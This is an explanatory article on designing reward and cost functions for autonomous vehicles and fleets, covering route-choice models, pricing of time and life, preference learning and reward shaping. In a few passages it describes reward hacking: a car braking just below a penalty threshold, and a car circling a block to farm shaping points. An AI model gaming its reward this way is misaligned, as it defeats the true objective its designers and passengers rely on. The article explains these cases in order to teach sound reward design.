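# Designing reward functions for autonomous vehicles and fleets

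## How a vehicle's objective differs from a driver's

In an autonomous vehicle, software controls when to brake, which lane to use and which road to take to the destination. Much of this software works by optimisation. Its designers write a formula that scores every possible drive, and an algorithm searches for driving that scores well. Engineers call the formula a reward function if high scores are good and a cost function if low scores are good. In writing it, the designers decide how many seconds a smoother ride is worth and whether delay to strangers counts at all. The operator of a fleet can give thousands of cars the same formula, and therefore the same objective.

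Human drivers answer the same questions roughly and from memory. A short drive illustrates what changes when a designer answers them instead.

### One drive and its score

A car has to carry a passenger across a small town to the railway station. Once a second the software reads the situation (the car's position and speed, the traffic around it) and selects an action, such as braking or steering. The rule that links situations to actions is the policy. Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021), in *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, define it as a map from each state to a probability distribution over actions, so a policy may leave some choices to chance. The whole sequence of situations and actions, from the kerb to the station, is the trajectory. The reward function $R$ gives a number to each step, computed from the situation $s_t$, the action $a_t$ and the situation that follows. The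 sum over the trajectory $\tau$ is the return:

$$G(\tau) = \sum_t R(s_t, a_t, s_{t+1})$$

Suppose the designers subtract 1 point for every second and 5 points for every hard brake. A delivery van blocks the lane halfway to the station. If the car waits, the drive lasts 200 seconds with no hard brake, and the return is −200. If the car squeezes past, the drive lasts 190 seconds but includes one hard brake for an oncoming cyclist, and the return is −195, so squeezing past is better by this formula. Traffic varies from day to day, so designers judge a policy by its expected return, the average over many drives. If squeezing past led to a hard brake on only half of those drives, its expected return would be −192.5.

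Reinforcement learning is training by trial and error. The car drives the route repeatedly, usually in a simulator, and after each batch of drives the algorithm adjusts the policy to make choices with high returns more likely. A motion planner instead generates several candidate trajectories, adds up the cost of each and carries out the one with the lowest total. In this example the costs are 200 and 195, which are the returns with the sign reversed, so both methods favor the same trajectory. That is why Knox and colleagues treat designing a reward and designing a cost function as equivalent problems. With either method, someone first had to decide that a hard brake is as bad as five lost seconds.

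That penalty may be too low, since the passenger may think that saving ten seconds isn't worth being thrown against the seat belt. With a penalty of 15 points, the second drive would score −205, and the car would wait behind the van. The formula also leaves out the cyclist. The true objective is what all these people want from the driving, whether or not anyone has written it down. The formula is a proxy reward, a measurable stand-in for the true objective, and the algorithm optimises the proxy.

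Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and Brunskill (2026), in *Specifying Reward Functions for RL Without Environment Sampling*, use separate symbols for a ground-truth reward that nobody can observe and the approximation that a designer or an algorithm supplies. To measure how well the two agree, they rank the same 500 trajectories under each and compute the correlation between the rankings. They could do this for their test cases, which include highway driving, because they had chosen the ground truth themselves. Designers of a real car have no ground-truth reward to compare with. Knox and colleagues looked for research on how to measure how well a reward function matches the interests of the people it affects, and in 2021 had found none.

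### How people choose a route

Drivers do not publish a formula, so transport researchers infer one from what drivers do. Their standard models deal with the choice of route, which is easier to observe than a manoeuvre around a van. Jamróz, Akman and colleagues (2024), in *Social impact of CAVs* (the letters stand for connected and autonomous vehicles), give the usual form. The utility of a route to a driver is the travel time the driver expects on it, with a minus sign, plus a random term that covers everything else. The driver takes the route with the highest utility. If the random terms are independent and follow a particular distribution, the Gumbel distribution, then the share of drivers who choose route A over route B is given by the logit formula:

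$$P_A = \frac{e^{-T_A/\beta}}{e^{-T_A/\beta} + e^{-T_B/\beta}}$$

Here $T_A$ and $T_B$ are the expected travel times and $\beta$ is the spread of the random terms, all in minutes. If route A takes 10 minutes, route B takes 12 and the spread is 2, the share of drivers on route A is $e^{-5}/(e^{-5}+e^{-6})$, or about 73%. The other 27% lose two minutes each, which averages to about 32 seconds across all drivers. The share on the faster route rises to 98% with a spread of 0.5 and falls to 60% with a spread of 5, the default in the simulations by Jamróz and colleagues. Only the difference between the two times matters, so routes of 60 and 62 minutes give the same split.

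An optimiser that is given both travel times and rewarded for minimising its own takes the 10-minute route every day, as long as it is one car among many. In the two-route network that Jamróz and colleagues simulate, the shorter route takes 5 minutes when empty but 25 minutes if all 1,000 drivers use it, while the longer route, then empty, takes 15.

The expected times come from memory. In the usual model, a driver's new estimate for a route is 80% the old estimate and 20% the latest experience, and the estimate for the route not taken stays the same. Suppose a driver expects 10 minutes on A and 12 on B, and one morning an accident makes A take 25. The estimate for A becomes 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 25 = 13 minutes, so the driver switches to B. The estimate for A stays at 13 until the driver takes A again, so one bad morning can keep the driver on the slower route permanently unless they occasionally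 try the route they expect to be slower. Jamróz and colleagues add such exploration by having their simulated drivers choose a route at random one time in ten.

Real drivers depart from the fastest route more often than the worked case suggests. In *Do People Use the Shortest Path?*, Zhu and Levinson (2015) used GPS to record trips by residents of Minneapolis–St. Paul and compared each with the fastest route at the time. About 34% of all trips followed the fastest route exactly, but only 13.5% of commutes did. Still, half of the trips took less than 30 seconds longer than the fastest route, and almost 90% took less than five minutes longer, in a region where the average commute was 24 minutes. Taxi drivers did no better at matching the fastest route. In *Searching for empirical evidence on traffic equilibrium*, Yildirimoglu and Kahraman (2018) found that about 28% of paths in GPS traces from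 Shenzhen fully matched it.

The random term in the formula captures drivers' tastes as well as their errors. *Wardrop Equilibrium Can Be Boundedly Rational* (2023) lists four sources of imperfect route choice: poor information, settling for a route that is good enough, plain mistakes, and the wish to explore. *Empirical Study of Effect of Dynamic Travel Time Information* (2020) adds habit, since drivers who correctly perceive a better route may still keep to their usual one until they become dissatisfied with it. On taste, Zhu and Levinson point to research showing that drivers care about tolls, stops, reliability, traffic lights and scenery, and some of the detours in their data may have been for dropping off a child or buying coffee. Jamróz and colleagues draw each driver's random terms once and then keep them fixed, which makes the terms look much more like standing preferences than daily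 misjudgement.

This matters to a designer who wants to improve on human drivers, because travel time is only a proxy for what a driver wants, even on a single trip. If the 27% on the 12-minute route misjudged the times, a car that minimises travel time helps them. If they dislike the motorway, the car saves them two minutes that they had already chosen to give up to avoid it.

### Four contrasts

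*URB* (Akman, Psarou and colleagues, 2025) introduces the Urban Routing Benchmark, a collection of 29 real road networks on which researchers can compare routing algorithms in simulation. It lists four ways route choice changes when vehicles make it instead of drivers. Vehicles use algorithms to search for the optimum, while people make behavioural decisions. Vehicles also follow a predefined reward instead of responding to costs as a person perceives them. That reward can include more than the vehicle's own travel time, and it can be shared or even collective.

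The search is the most visible difference and probably the least important. The predefined reward matters more because designers weigh the outcomes months before the drive, whereas a driver weighs them on the road. A driver who is late accepts risks they would refuse when not in a hurry, and an outsider can only estimate the trade-off from the driver's behaviour. In a designed vehicle, the trade-off is a recorded number that other people can read, dispute and change, and it applies on every trip until they change it.

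In the benchmark, a human driver's reward is the negative of their own travel time, while an autonomous vehicle's reward can be any linear combination of its own travel time, its group's and that of all traffic, with positive or negative weights. *RouteRL* (Akman, Psarou and colleagues, 2025) describes the simulator underlying the benchmark. The simulator offers six predefined objectives, including one labelled malicious, which maximises the delay of the other group.

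*Autonomous vehicles need social awareness to find optima in multi-agent reinforcement learning* (Psarou, Gorczyca and colleagues, 2025) starts from the premise that vehicles' objectives, unlike those of human drivers, need not be selfish. *Collective Autonomous Vehicle Routing Needs Social Awareness for Coexistence with Human Drivers* (Psarou, Rams and colleagues, 2026) develops a later version of the idea, in which each vehicle is penalised for its own travel time plus a weight times the delay it causes everyone else. In the earlier example of routes taking 10 and 12 minutes, suppose one more car delays the other drivers by 5 minutes in total on the faster route and by 1 minute on the slower one. At a weight of zero, the penalties are 10 and 12, so the car takes the faster route. It switches to the slower route once the weight exceeds one half; at a weight of one, for example, the penalties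 are 15 and 13.

The drivers in these models are selfish because the modellers made them so. Real drivers do think of others, and wave each other through at junctions every day, but they cannot calculate the total delay they cause across a city. Psarou and colleagues calculate it for a vehicle by simulating the day again without that vehicle. For 400 vehicles and 10,000 days of training, they count four million extra runs.

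A reward shared across a fleet is even further from any objective a single driver could adopt. In simulations by Jamróz and colleagues, a fleet operator decides each day how many of its cars take each route. Because the score is the fleet's total, the operator can send some cars down the slower road when the others gain more than those cars lose. A single driver cannot make this trade because they control only one car.

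### Better optimisation and different aims

A designed vehicle can differ from a human driver in skill and in aims, independently. It might pursue an ordinary aim, such as arriving early, more thoroughly than a person can, or it might pursue an aim that no individual driver would have, such as the lowest total delay for a fleet. People sometimes sum up these contrasts by saying that a designed vehicle is not bounded by human rationality, but this phrase doesn't distinguish between the two differences.

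How skilfully an autonomous vehicle chooses routes depends on its algorithm. Jamróz and colleagues list its potential advantages over a human driver as better information, greater computing power, freedom from perception error, instant adaptation and the ability to decide as a group. Their fleet does beat human drivers in some settings, but their model assumes the fleet knows in advance exactly how many people will take each route. They acknowledge that real vehicles will lack such precise information and will probably have to learn.

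Learning the best route is difficult when many vehicles learn at once. In *Autonomous Vehicles Using Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Routing Decisions*, Psarou, Akman and colleagues (2025) tested this on a network of two routes with 22 drivers. When they replaced one driver with a learning vehicle, every algorithm they tried quickly found the best route. When they replaced ten drivers at once, only two algorithms found the solution over 8,000 simulated days (about 22 years), both of them variants of proximal policy optimisation. Some of the others already failed with four learners. Each vehicle learns from travel times that the other learners keep changing, so what it has learned may no longer be true.

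On the larger networks of the Urban Routing Benchmark, too, trained vehicles rarely outperformed the simulated drivers. These drivers were hard to beat because they always took the route with the lowest remembered time. Akman and colleagues had switched off their perception error, habit and exploration because many of the richer settings gave unstable results. The same algorithms might do better against real commuters. But the GPS data from Minneapolis suggest that a single car can't save its passenger much time by choosing routes perfectly, since half of all trips are already within 30 seconds of the best route.

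A vehicle with a different aim can behave differently from a driver without being more skilled. In the two-route experiment, the single learning vehicle had the same reward as the driver it replaced and ended up making the same choice, so the traffic stayed as it was. Psarou and colleagues expect this of any suitable algorithm once traffic has settled into an equilibrium, a state in which no driver can save time by switching routes alone. Jamróz and colleagues instead gave a fleet the aim of minimising the human drivers' travel time, and it sent virtually all its cars down the slower road, a policy that takes little skill to carry out but that hardly any commuter would choose.

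The reward formula and the search algorithm interact, because a more thorough search is more likely to find flaws in the formula. Suppose a vehicle's software counts braking as hard only above some threshold. A weak algorithm may never exploit this, while a strong one may find that braking just below the threshold at every corner incurs no penalty. This is a small case of reward hacking, which means raising the proxy reward in a way that lowers the true objective.

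## Choosing the outcomes to reward and how much each counts

The formula in the station example had one term for seconds and one for hard brakes, but none for the cyclist. Designers of a real reward function have to start by listing everything about a drive that matters to somebody. Knox and colleagues list eight attributes. The first seven are progress along the route, travel time, crashes, compliance with the law, fuel use, wear on the car and the passenger's experience. The eighth groups together the drive's effects outside the vehicle, including pollution and the effects on people in other cars, pedestrians, cyclists and the public body that maintains the road.

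Different people care about different items on the list. A taxi company pays for tyres and brake pads, which its passengers rarely think about. Residents of a side street gain nothing when cars use it as a short cut. Knox and colleagues also count manufacturers, regulators and research funders as stakeholders. They expect the weight on each group's interests to differ between vehicles and, for the same vehicle, between regions with different driving cultures. A designer can write a separate reward function for each setting, or a single one that takes the setting as an input.

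Published reward functions often have far fewer terms than this list. Abouelazm, Michel and Zöllner (2024), in *A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning*, sorted the terms into safety, progress, comfort and traffic rules, and nine of the publications they reviewed had no comfort term. The simplest safety term is a fixed penalty for any collision, so a bump at walking pace gets the same penalty as hitting a pedestrian at high speed. Some designers set different penalties for hitting pedestrians, vehicles and fixed objects, and in one version the penalty grows with the square of the car's speed.

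### Three attributes that are hard to define

Progress looks like the easy one. Let $d_t$ be the length of route remaining at step $t$ and $d_0$ the length at the start. The natural measure of progress in one step is the share of the route that the car has just covered:

$$\text{progress}_t = \frac{d_{t-1} - d_t}{d_0}$$

Over a completed trip, these shares add up to 1. Knox and colleagues test the measure on two imaginary ride services. One always stops halfway, and the other completes half of its trips and cancels the rest before they start. The first earns 0.5 on every trip, and the second earns 1 half the time and 0 otherwise, so both average 0.5. The researchers would choose the second service for their own commutes. A passenger whose ride never starts is at least still at home and can make other plans.

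Rewarding only arrival ranks the two services correctly, at 0 and 0.5, but a car that stops 50 metres short because of roadworks scores the same as a car that never came. Knox and colleagues suggest scoring each drop-off point by its usefulness to the passenger, which they suspect is generally lowest at points far from both the start and the destination. That usefulness depends on facts a car rarely has. A passenger going to a pharmacy might want urgent medicine or a snack, and being left two streets away matters much more if it's medicine. The car could make a rough estimate, or passengers could choose to tell it that the trip is important.

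It is hard to set a weight for obeying the law because the penalties for breaking it come in different units. A driver may pay a fine, lose hours to police and courts, or go to prison, and there is no obvious way to convert one into another. The offence also uses police and court resources. If the designer includes these, the reward may count some of them twice, because they may already be in the collision term. Someone also has to encode each region's driving laws and penalties.

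Even where a fine is the only penalty, a reward function that weights a violation by its expected fine can favor breaking the law to save less than a minute. If police catch one offender in a thousand, a $200 fine costs 20 cents per violation on average. If time is valued at $20 an hour, that is worth 36 seconds, so a car with no other reason to stop would run a red light to avoid a 40-second wait.

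The passenger's experience is the vaguest of the three. Knox and colleagues give the example of a driver who brakes later than the passenger would like. The passenger is briefly frightened, unsure whether the driver has seen the hazard, although the car is never in danger. No collision term measures this fear. A survey after each ride might, but people report their own experience with bias, and a questionnaire on every trip is a nuisance. Repeat bookings may be a better sign, but they come late and also depend on the fare. Abouelazm and colleagues discuss the industry standard for comfort, which measures vibration reaching the passenger's spine. They consider it impractical for cars whose passengers keep changing, because its results vary with age, height and length of exposure. Designers mostly penalise strong acceleration and jerk, the rate at which acceleration changes, because the car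 can measure both.

### The weighted sum and where it breaks

With the attributes chosen, designers usually multiply each by a weight and add:

$$G(\tau) = w_1 \Phi_1(\tau) + w_2 \Phi_2(\tau) + \dots + w_n \Phi_n(\tau)$$

Here $\Phi_i(\tau)$ is the total of attribute $i$ over the drive, such as the number of hard brakes, and $w_i$ is its weight. In the station example, the weights were −1 per second and −5 per hard brake. The ratio of two weights sets the trade-off between their attributes, and a weighted sum applies the same trade-off everywhere. A hard brake always counts as much as five seconds, whether the passenger is early or late, and whether it is the first hard brake of the trip or the twentieth.

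Knox and colleagues point out that a weighted sum of outcomes cannot express some aims. Suppose a drive should score 1 if the car arrives without a collision and 0 otherwise. Weights of 1 for arriving and −1 for a collision give the right score in three of the four possible cases. But if the car collides and fails to arrive, the sum is −1 instead of 0. Any pair of weights that corrects this case gives the wrong score in at least one of the others.

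A more ordinary example is a passenger whose train leaves 195 seconds after the car sets off. Squeezing past the van takes 190 seconds and waiting takes 200, so saving those ten seconds saves the passenger the whole wait for the next train. If the train leaves after ten minutes instead, saving them is worth almost nothing. The designer can fix the sum by adding an attribute for missing the train, but the car then needs access to the timetable. Many failures of this kind can be fixed in a similar way.

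The weights often come from trial and error. Knox and colleagues suspect this is partly because researchers have no principled way to compare a metre of progress with a scrape on the door.

### Putting everything in money

Engineers who plan around risk have had to choose such numbers anyway. In this work, *risk* usually means the size of a bad outcome multiplied by its probability. *Away from Trolley Problems and Toward Risk Management* (2020) reproduces an example from a Google patent, in which a car considers moving into the left lane to get a better view of a traffic light. Being hit by an oncoming vehicle has a magnitude of 20,000 and a probability of 0.01%, so its risk is 2, which is weighed against the value of the better view. In *Don't Get Yourself into Trouble! Risk-aware Decision-Making for Autonomous Vehicles* (2021), the loss of a life is valued at $10 million, a figure taken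 from the recommended insurance cover for company vehicles. *Risk-based path planning for autonomous vehicles* (2022) gave pedestrians the highest value on its risk map, but said that no exact rules existed for choosing the values and that psychologists should work out precise ones.

Knox and colleagues propose a more systematic version, in which every attribute is measured in dollars so that the designer can add them without further weights. The return of a drive would then be the change in net profit it is expected to cause, summed over all stakeholders. For outcomes without a market price, the designer would ask how much people are willing to pay for them. Researchers already use money as the reward in stock trading and tax collection, but Knox and colleagues knew of nobody who had used it to train an autonomous vehicle.

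Death is the hardest outcome to price, but it has an official figure, the value of a statistical life. This figure is a price for small changes in the risk of dying. Suppose 100,000 people each pay $142 to reduce their own chance of dying by 1 in 100,000. Together they pay $14.2 million, and on average one fewer of them dies. People make such trades implicitly, and the US Department of Transportation's *Revised Departmental Guidance 2016* (2016) gives choices of jobs and consumer products as examples. The department's *Departmental Guidance on Valuation of a Statistical Life in Economic Analysis* (2021), which it keeps up to date, currently sets the figure at $14.2 million for analyses with a base year of 2025. The figure for 2020, which Knox and colleagues cite, was $11.6 million.

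With a price for time as well, the designer can work out how much danger a minute is worth. At $20 an hour, a minute is worth 33 cents. The largest acceptable rise in the chance of a death is then

$$\Delta p = \frac{\$20/60}{\$11{,}600{,}000} \approx 2.9 \times 10^{-8}$$

or about 2.9 in 100 million. A manoeuvre that saves one minute and adds less risk than this has a positive value in money, leaving aside injuries, comfort and damage. The department's own 2024 prices, $21.80 an hour for personal travel and $13.7 million for a statistical life, give 2.7 in 100 million.

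The US Department of Transportation's *Preparing a Benefit-Cost Analysis* (2026) applies these prices to an imaginary rail crossing. A thousand cars a day wait there for an average of two minutes, with 1.52 people in each, and trains have killed seven people in ten years. The lost time is valued at $403,155 a year and the deaths at $9.59 million a year, so the waiting counts as much as about one death every 34 years.

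Putting weights in dollars also makes the smaller ones easier to debate. At $21.80 an hour, a second is worth 0.6 cents, so the five-second penalty for a hard brake in the station example comes to 3 cents, and the alternative fifteen-second penalty to 9 cents. A passenger who doesn't know what a reward function is can still tell an engineer that 3 cents is too little. The US Department of Transportation (2024) values injuries on a six-level scale from minor to not survivable, which designers could use instead of one fixed penalty for every crash.

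### Objections to pricing

The official prices are imprecise. The US Department of Transportation's *Revised Departmental Guidance 2013* (2013) set the central value of a statistical life at $9.1 million, with alternatives of $5.2 million and $12.9 million. A car that used the lowest figure would accept about two and a half times as much risk to save a minute as a car that used the highest.

Agencies also value travel time differently. Caltrans (2026), California's transport department, lists the federal values as $21.80 an hour for local personal travel, $28.20 for personal travel between cities and $37.20 for trucks and business travel. Its own default for personal travel is $16.45, in 2021 dollars. The US Department of Transportation bases the federal values on a percentage of hourly earnings. An operator that applied this method to each passenger separately would have its cars take more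 risks to save a banker's time than a cleaner's. Using a single average for everyone avoids that, but misstates what most individuals would pay to save time.

It is also unclear whether saving ten seconds is worth a sixth as much as saving a minute. In its 1997 guidance, the US Department of Transportation recorded an argument that people can put a large block of saved time to some other use but can do little with small savings. Most of the decisions a car makes on the road save seconds. If those seconds are worth less than their share of an hour, a car rewarded at a constant rate for each second saved will take too many risks to save them.

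Changes in government policy can determine which outcomes have a dollar value. In May 2025 the federal department removed its values for carbon dioxide, while Caltrans still uses $48 a ton. A reward built from the federal list would therefore penalize emissions only through the cost of fuel. Values for lives can also change with policy. According to PolicyRisk's *Kids' Lives No Longer Double-Worth*, the US Consumer Product Safety Commission valued a child's life at twice an adult's from 2024 and withdrew that rule in February 2026.

 

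A dollar total over all stakeholders is also the same whoever is hurt, so it doesn't show who bears the risk. People who buy a safer car pay to reduce their own risk, but when a car hurries past a cyclist, its passenger benefits while much of the danger falls on the cyclist, who never agreed to the trade. And because time is priced per person, a car with four passengers may expose a pedestrian to four times as much risk for each minute saved as a car with one.

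Designers who refuse to use prices still imply a price for a life through the weights they choose for seconds and collisions, and leaving it unstated makes it harder to find. A more practical difficulty is that designers can't use a price without also estimating the probability of the harm. At 2.9 deaths in 100 million manoeuvres, an engineer would expect one death in about 34 million repetitions, so no test drive can show whether a car is above or below the line. In the planner that used a $10 million value for a life, the designers chose the collision probabilities arbitrarily because they had no suitable accident data.

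### Learning the weights from people

Designers can also try to infer the weights from what people do or choose. The oldest source is demonstrations, usually analyzed with inverse reinforcement learning, which searches for a reward function that would make people's recorded driving a good choice. Suppose a driver waits behind the van when squeezing past would save ten seconds but require one hard brake. If the penalty for each second is 1 point, this driver's penalty for a hard brake must be more than 10. If the same driver squeezes past when it would save twenty seconds, the penalty must be less than 20. More drives narrow the range, provided the driver is consistent. Drivers often aren't, as the earlier evidence on route choice suggests, so the algorithm needs a way to distinguish preferences from mistakes.

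A car can learn from demonstrations without anyone working out weights. In *DriveMLP*, Canevaro, Schmidt and colleagues (2026) trained a car in a simulator that replays recorded traffic, and rewarded it at each step for being close to the recorded human driver's position and speed. They compared this with other ways of training the same network on nuPlan, a benchmark built from more than 1,500 hours of human driving in four cities. In tests where the surrounding cars react, their policy scored 86.5, compared with 58.7 for a form of inverse reinforcement learning and 32.4 for plain copying of the driver's recorded actions.

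That is a large gain in driving skill, but the reward doesn't account for why the human drove that way. As long as it hits nothing, a car half a metre to the left of the recorded path gets the same penalty as one half a metre to the right, even if a cyclist is on one side. Nobody can tell from the formula how many seconds a hard brake is worth, either.

Choices between pairs of drives are easier to interpret. A person sees two drives, A and B, and picks one. Most methods then assume the Bradley–Terry model, in which the probability of preferring A depends on the difference between the two returns:

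$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(G(A) - G(B))}}$$

If drives A and B have equal returns, the probability that a person chooses A is 50%. It rises to 73% if A's return is 1 point higher and to 88% if it is 2 points higher. This is the same logit formula used for route choice, with returns in place of travel times. The algorithm adjusts the weights to make the choices people made as probable as possible.

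Suppose, for example, that 73% of passengers would rather spend ten extra seconds in the car than have one hard brake, and that they split evenly when the alternative is twenty extra seconds. The even split means that a hard brake has the same penalty as twenty extra seconds. The 73% means that its penalty is 1 point larger than the penalty for ten extra seconds. Ten extra seconds therefore have a penalty of 1 point, which makes the penalty 0.1 points for each extra second and 2 points for a hard brake.

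The model assumes that people choose most consistently when the returns differ most. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues acknowledge that this assumption can be limiting. They also test a version without noise, in which a person always picks the drive with the higher return and each answer rules out some weights.

A third approach, inverse reward design, takes its evidence from the designer. Designers typically adjust a reward function until the car drives well in a few test towns, then treat it as final. In inverse reward design, an algorithm instead treats that function as evidence of what the designer wanted in those towns. If none of the towns had tram tracks, the function is no evidence of how the car should behave on them, even though it still produces a definite number there.

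Knox and colleagues describe two weaknesses that all three approaches share. First, the designer traditionally still chooses the attributes, and the algorithm learns only their weights. Neural networks can learn a reward without a fixed list of attributes, but that reward is harder to inspect. Second, there is no obvious way to check the result, because the true objective is unknown. Simple checks on the finished formula can still catch some of the errors.

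### Preferences over imagined drives

Collecting pairs of drives can be expensive or dangerous, because people can only rule out bad driving if some of the drives are bad. EARS (Experience-Free Autonomous Reward Specification), a method that Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues published in 2026, requires no driving. Two language models first hold a structured conversation, one as a stakeholder and the other as a facilitator. They propose objectives, drop those the vehicle could not measure, and write a short program to compute each of the rest. They also guess the lowest and highest total each one could reach over a drive.

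The second stage makes up drives, each a list of summary values, such as average speed and number of close approaches, picked at random from these ranges. The algorithm generates many pairs of drives and asks about the pair on which the remaining candidate reward functions disagree most. The two drives in a pair differ in at most two attributes, which should make them easier to compare. The algorithm fits the weights after 1,000 or 2,000 answers, depending on whether the answers contain noise.

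The researchers tested EARS on a fleet of autonomous vehicles on a simulated highway, with two different ground-truth rewards. One was the average speed of all vehicles. The other combined speed with safe gaps and gentle acceleration. For comparison, they asked a language model to write the reward function directly, giving it no description of the aim, a realistic description, or a very detailed one based on the ground truth's code. They measured the results with the rank correlation from the previous section, which runs from −1 to 1. Leaving ties aside, a correlation of 0.9 means that the two rewards put 95% of all pairs of drives in the same order, and a correlation of 0 means that they do so for half of the pairs, as expected by chance.

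For average speed, EARS reached 0.90 when the preferences came from the ground truth. Direct prompting reached 0.67 with no description, 0.94 with the realistic one and 1.00 with the detailed one. One sentence can describe an aim this simple, so a thousand comparisons add nothing to that description.

The combined aim was much harder to put into words. Direct prompting scored only 0.27 with the realistic description and 0.17 with the detailed one. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues report that EARS did substantially better than prompting in such cases when it learned from ground-truth preferences. When it learned instead from preferences that a language model supplied using the same written descriptions, EARS scored about 0 with the realistic description and 0.20 with the detailed one, with wide margins of error. This version, which needs no ground truth, barely worked on the highway task that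 most resembles a real trade-off, although it did well on some of the study's medical tasks.

The answers to these questions came from a ground-truth function or a language model, not from drivers or passengers. The ground-truth function was defined on real drives and couldn't be applied to imagined ones, so the researchers fitted a translation between the two. They fitted it on the same 500 drives they later used to score the results, which probably makes the method look somewhat better than it is. EARS needed no more preferences than two methods that learn from real drives, and often needed fewer. The researchers leave it to a future study with human participants to test whether people can give sensible answers about drives that may be physically impossible.

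### How people drive and how they want to be driven

*Do You Want Your Autonomous Car To Drive Like You?* (2018) found that people typically preferred, as passengers, a more defensive driving style than their own. This conflicts with the idea behind learning from demonstrations, that a car should drive as its owner does. The researchers first recorded how people drove in several scenarios. In a second session, the same people compared their own style, without knowing it was theirs, with a more defensive and a more aggressive one. They also tended to prefer whichever style they believed was closest to their own.

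A later simulator study of how a car positions itself within its lane, *Exploring the Influence of Driving Context on Lateral Driving Style Preferences* (2024), supports this. Only some participants preferred a style like their own, while the majority preferred a passive style that adapted to oncoming traffic. However, only 47% of participants clearly perceived the differences between styles, while 50% perceived them partially and 3% not at all.

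One likely reason for the gap is the late braking described earlier. A driver who brakes late knows when the braking will come, but the same person riding as a passenger does not and finds the same manoeuvre less pleasant. If so, inverse reinforcement learning could recover a driver's weights perfectly and still produce a car that the driver dislikes riding in.

Asking passengers to compare rides avoids this problem, but only for things they can feel. Passengers can't sense whether a manoeuvre raised the chance of a death by 1 in 100 million or by 10 in 100 million. Their sense of safety also depends on things other than risk. The University of Michigan School of Information describes a 2019 study in which riders rated their safety 8.9% to 13.8% higher when they believed the car had an agreeable, conscientious or emotionally stable personality. It therefore makes sense to base the weight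 on jerk on passengers' choices and the weight on collisions on something else, such as the official prices, despite their faults.

### Rewards the passenger can switch

Even a well-measured average preference suits few people exactly, and the same person may want a quick ride in the morning and a smooth one at night. Robert, one of the Michigan researchers, imagines a shared car that reads a driving style from the rider's phone. Braoui, Bouali and Farhi (2026) built a simulated car that takes spoken requests, described in *An LLM-Explainable DRL Framework for Passenger-Directed Autonomous Driving*. A language model classifies each request as *fast*, *comfort* or *stop*, and the car switches to the matching reward and policy, mid-trip if necessary.

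The fast and comfort rewards use mostly the same terms with different weights:

| Term, scored once a second | Fast | Comfort |
|---|---|---|
| Speed as a share of the limit | 3 | 1.5 |
| Gap to the car ahead, scored by how common it is among human drivers | 3 | 1.5 |
| Penalty when less than two seconds from a collision | 2 | 2 |
| Penalty for jerk, squared | 0 | 1 |

In comfort mode, a change in acceleration of 2 metres per second squared within one second incurs a 4-point penalty, while a second at the full speed limit earns only 1.5 points. This encourages the car to speed up gradually. Fast mode has no penalty for the same change in acceleration. Penalties for collisions, speeding and running red lights are identical in both modes, and when the car rejects a request for safety reasons, another language model explains why. In simulations of a road with one lane in each direction, the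 car obeyed the traffic rules and switched reliably between modes.

Braoui and colleagues trained separate policies for fast and comfort driving. Training a policy for each mode becomes laborious when there are many modes. Knox and colleagues describe an alternative, multi-objective reinforcement learning, which lets the designer choose the weights after training. The software learns a set of policies, then estimates which is best for the weights it is given. An operator could change the weight on fuel use each week as fuel prices change, without retraining the car, and a passenger could adjust the driving style with a slider instead of buttons for preset modes.

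Letting passengers switch modes is easiest to defend when they bear the consequences themselves, as when they trade time against smoothness. The table also includes a trade that affects the people in the car ahead, who have no say in the mode. From comfort to fast mode, the reward for speed doubles while the penalty for nearly hitting the car ahead stays at 2, so the same near-collision cancels only half as much speed. Raising that penalty to 4 in fast mode would keep the trade-off between speed and near-collisions the same whichever mode the passenger chooses.

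## Writing a reward the vehicle can learn from

A reward function can measure the right outcomes with the right weights and still be useless for training, because most of a drive's value comes at the end. Suppose the trip to the station earns 50 points on arrival and nothing before. An untrained policy brakes and steers almost at random, so it practically never reaches the station. Nearly every drive scores 0, and those scores give the algorithm no basis for making one action more likely than another.

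Designers usually respond with reward shaping, which is extra reward for intermediate behaviour. It guides learning but does not measure an outcome anyone wants. Many published driving rewards include shaping, but it can go badly wrong. Suppose the station is 2 km away and the designers add 1 point for every 10 metres the car moves closer. A direct drive at 10 metres per second takes 200 seconds and earns 250 points, 200 for progress and 50 for arriving.

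On the way, the car passes a square block with sides of 100 metres. A lap of the block takes 40 seconds and earns 10 points, because the car gains points on the side leading towards the station and loses none on the opposite side, which leads away from it. If drives end after 30 minutes, the highest-scoring policy is to circle the block 40 times and then go to the station, which earns 650 points in total and gets the passenger there almost 27 minutes late.

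The obvious repair is to subtract 1 point for every 10 metres the car moves away. A lap then earns nothing.

### Shaping that leaves the best policy unchanged

This repair is a special case of a general rule, which Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, proved. The designer first chooses a potential $\Phi$, a number for each situation, such as minus the distance left to drive. The extra reward for moving from situation $s$ to situation $s'$ is then

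$$F(s, s') = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

Here $\gamma$ is the discount factor, a number up to 1 by which the algorithm multiplies a reward for each step it has to wait. The station example has no discount, so $\gamma$ is 1. Over a drive of $T$ steps, each potential appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, and everything between the first and the last cancels:

$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} \gamma^t F(s_t, s_{t+1}) = \gamma^T \Phi(s_T) - \Phi(s_0)$$

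A lap of the block begins and ends in the same place, so with $\gamma = 1$ it adds zero. If the potential is also 0 wherever a drive ends, the total is $-\Phi(s_0)$, which depends only on the starting point. In the example, this adds 200 points to every drive, so it can't change which policy is best. With a discount factor below 1, a single lap may add or subtract a little, but the total for the whole drive is still fixed.

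The condition about endings is easy to overlook. Suppose the car abandons its passenger halfway, where the potential is −100. If the designers leave the potential at −100, the drive still earns 100 points for half the journey, the same flaw as in the progress measure in the previous section. If they set it to 0, the abandoned drive earns the same 200 points as a completed one, which then scores higher only by the 50 points for arriving.

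Ng and colleagues also proved that, apart from rescaling the whole reward, no other form is safe in every environment. They traced some well-known shaping failures to extra rewards that did not come from a potential. The ideal potential would be the highest return the car can still achieve from each situation. The best action would then score 0 on average and every worse action less than 0, so the car would only have to look one step ahead. Designers don't know this return before training, but the remaining distance is a rough substitute.

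### Long rewards

Many terms in driving rewards do not have this form. A penalty for every second the car spends away from the middle of the lane can change the best policy. That is acceptable if people want cars in the middle of the lane, but it is a risk if the designers added the penalty only to speed up learning.

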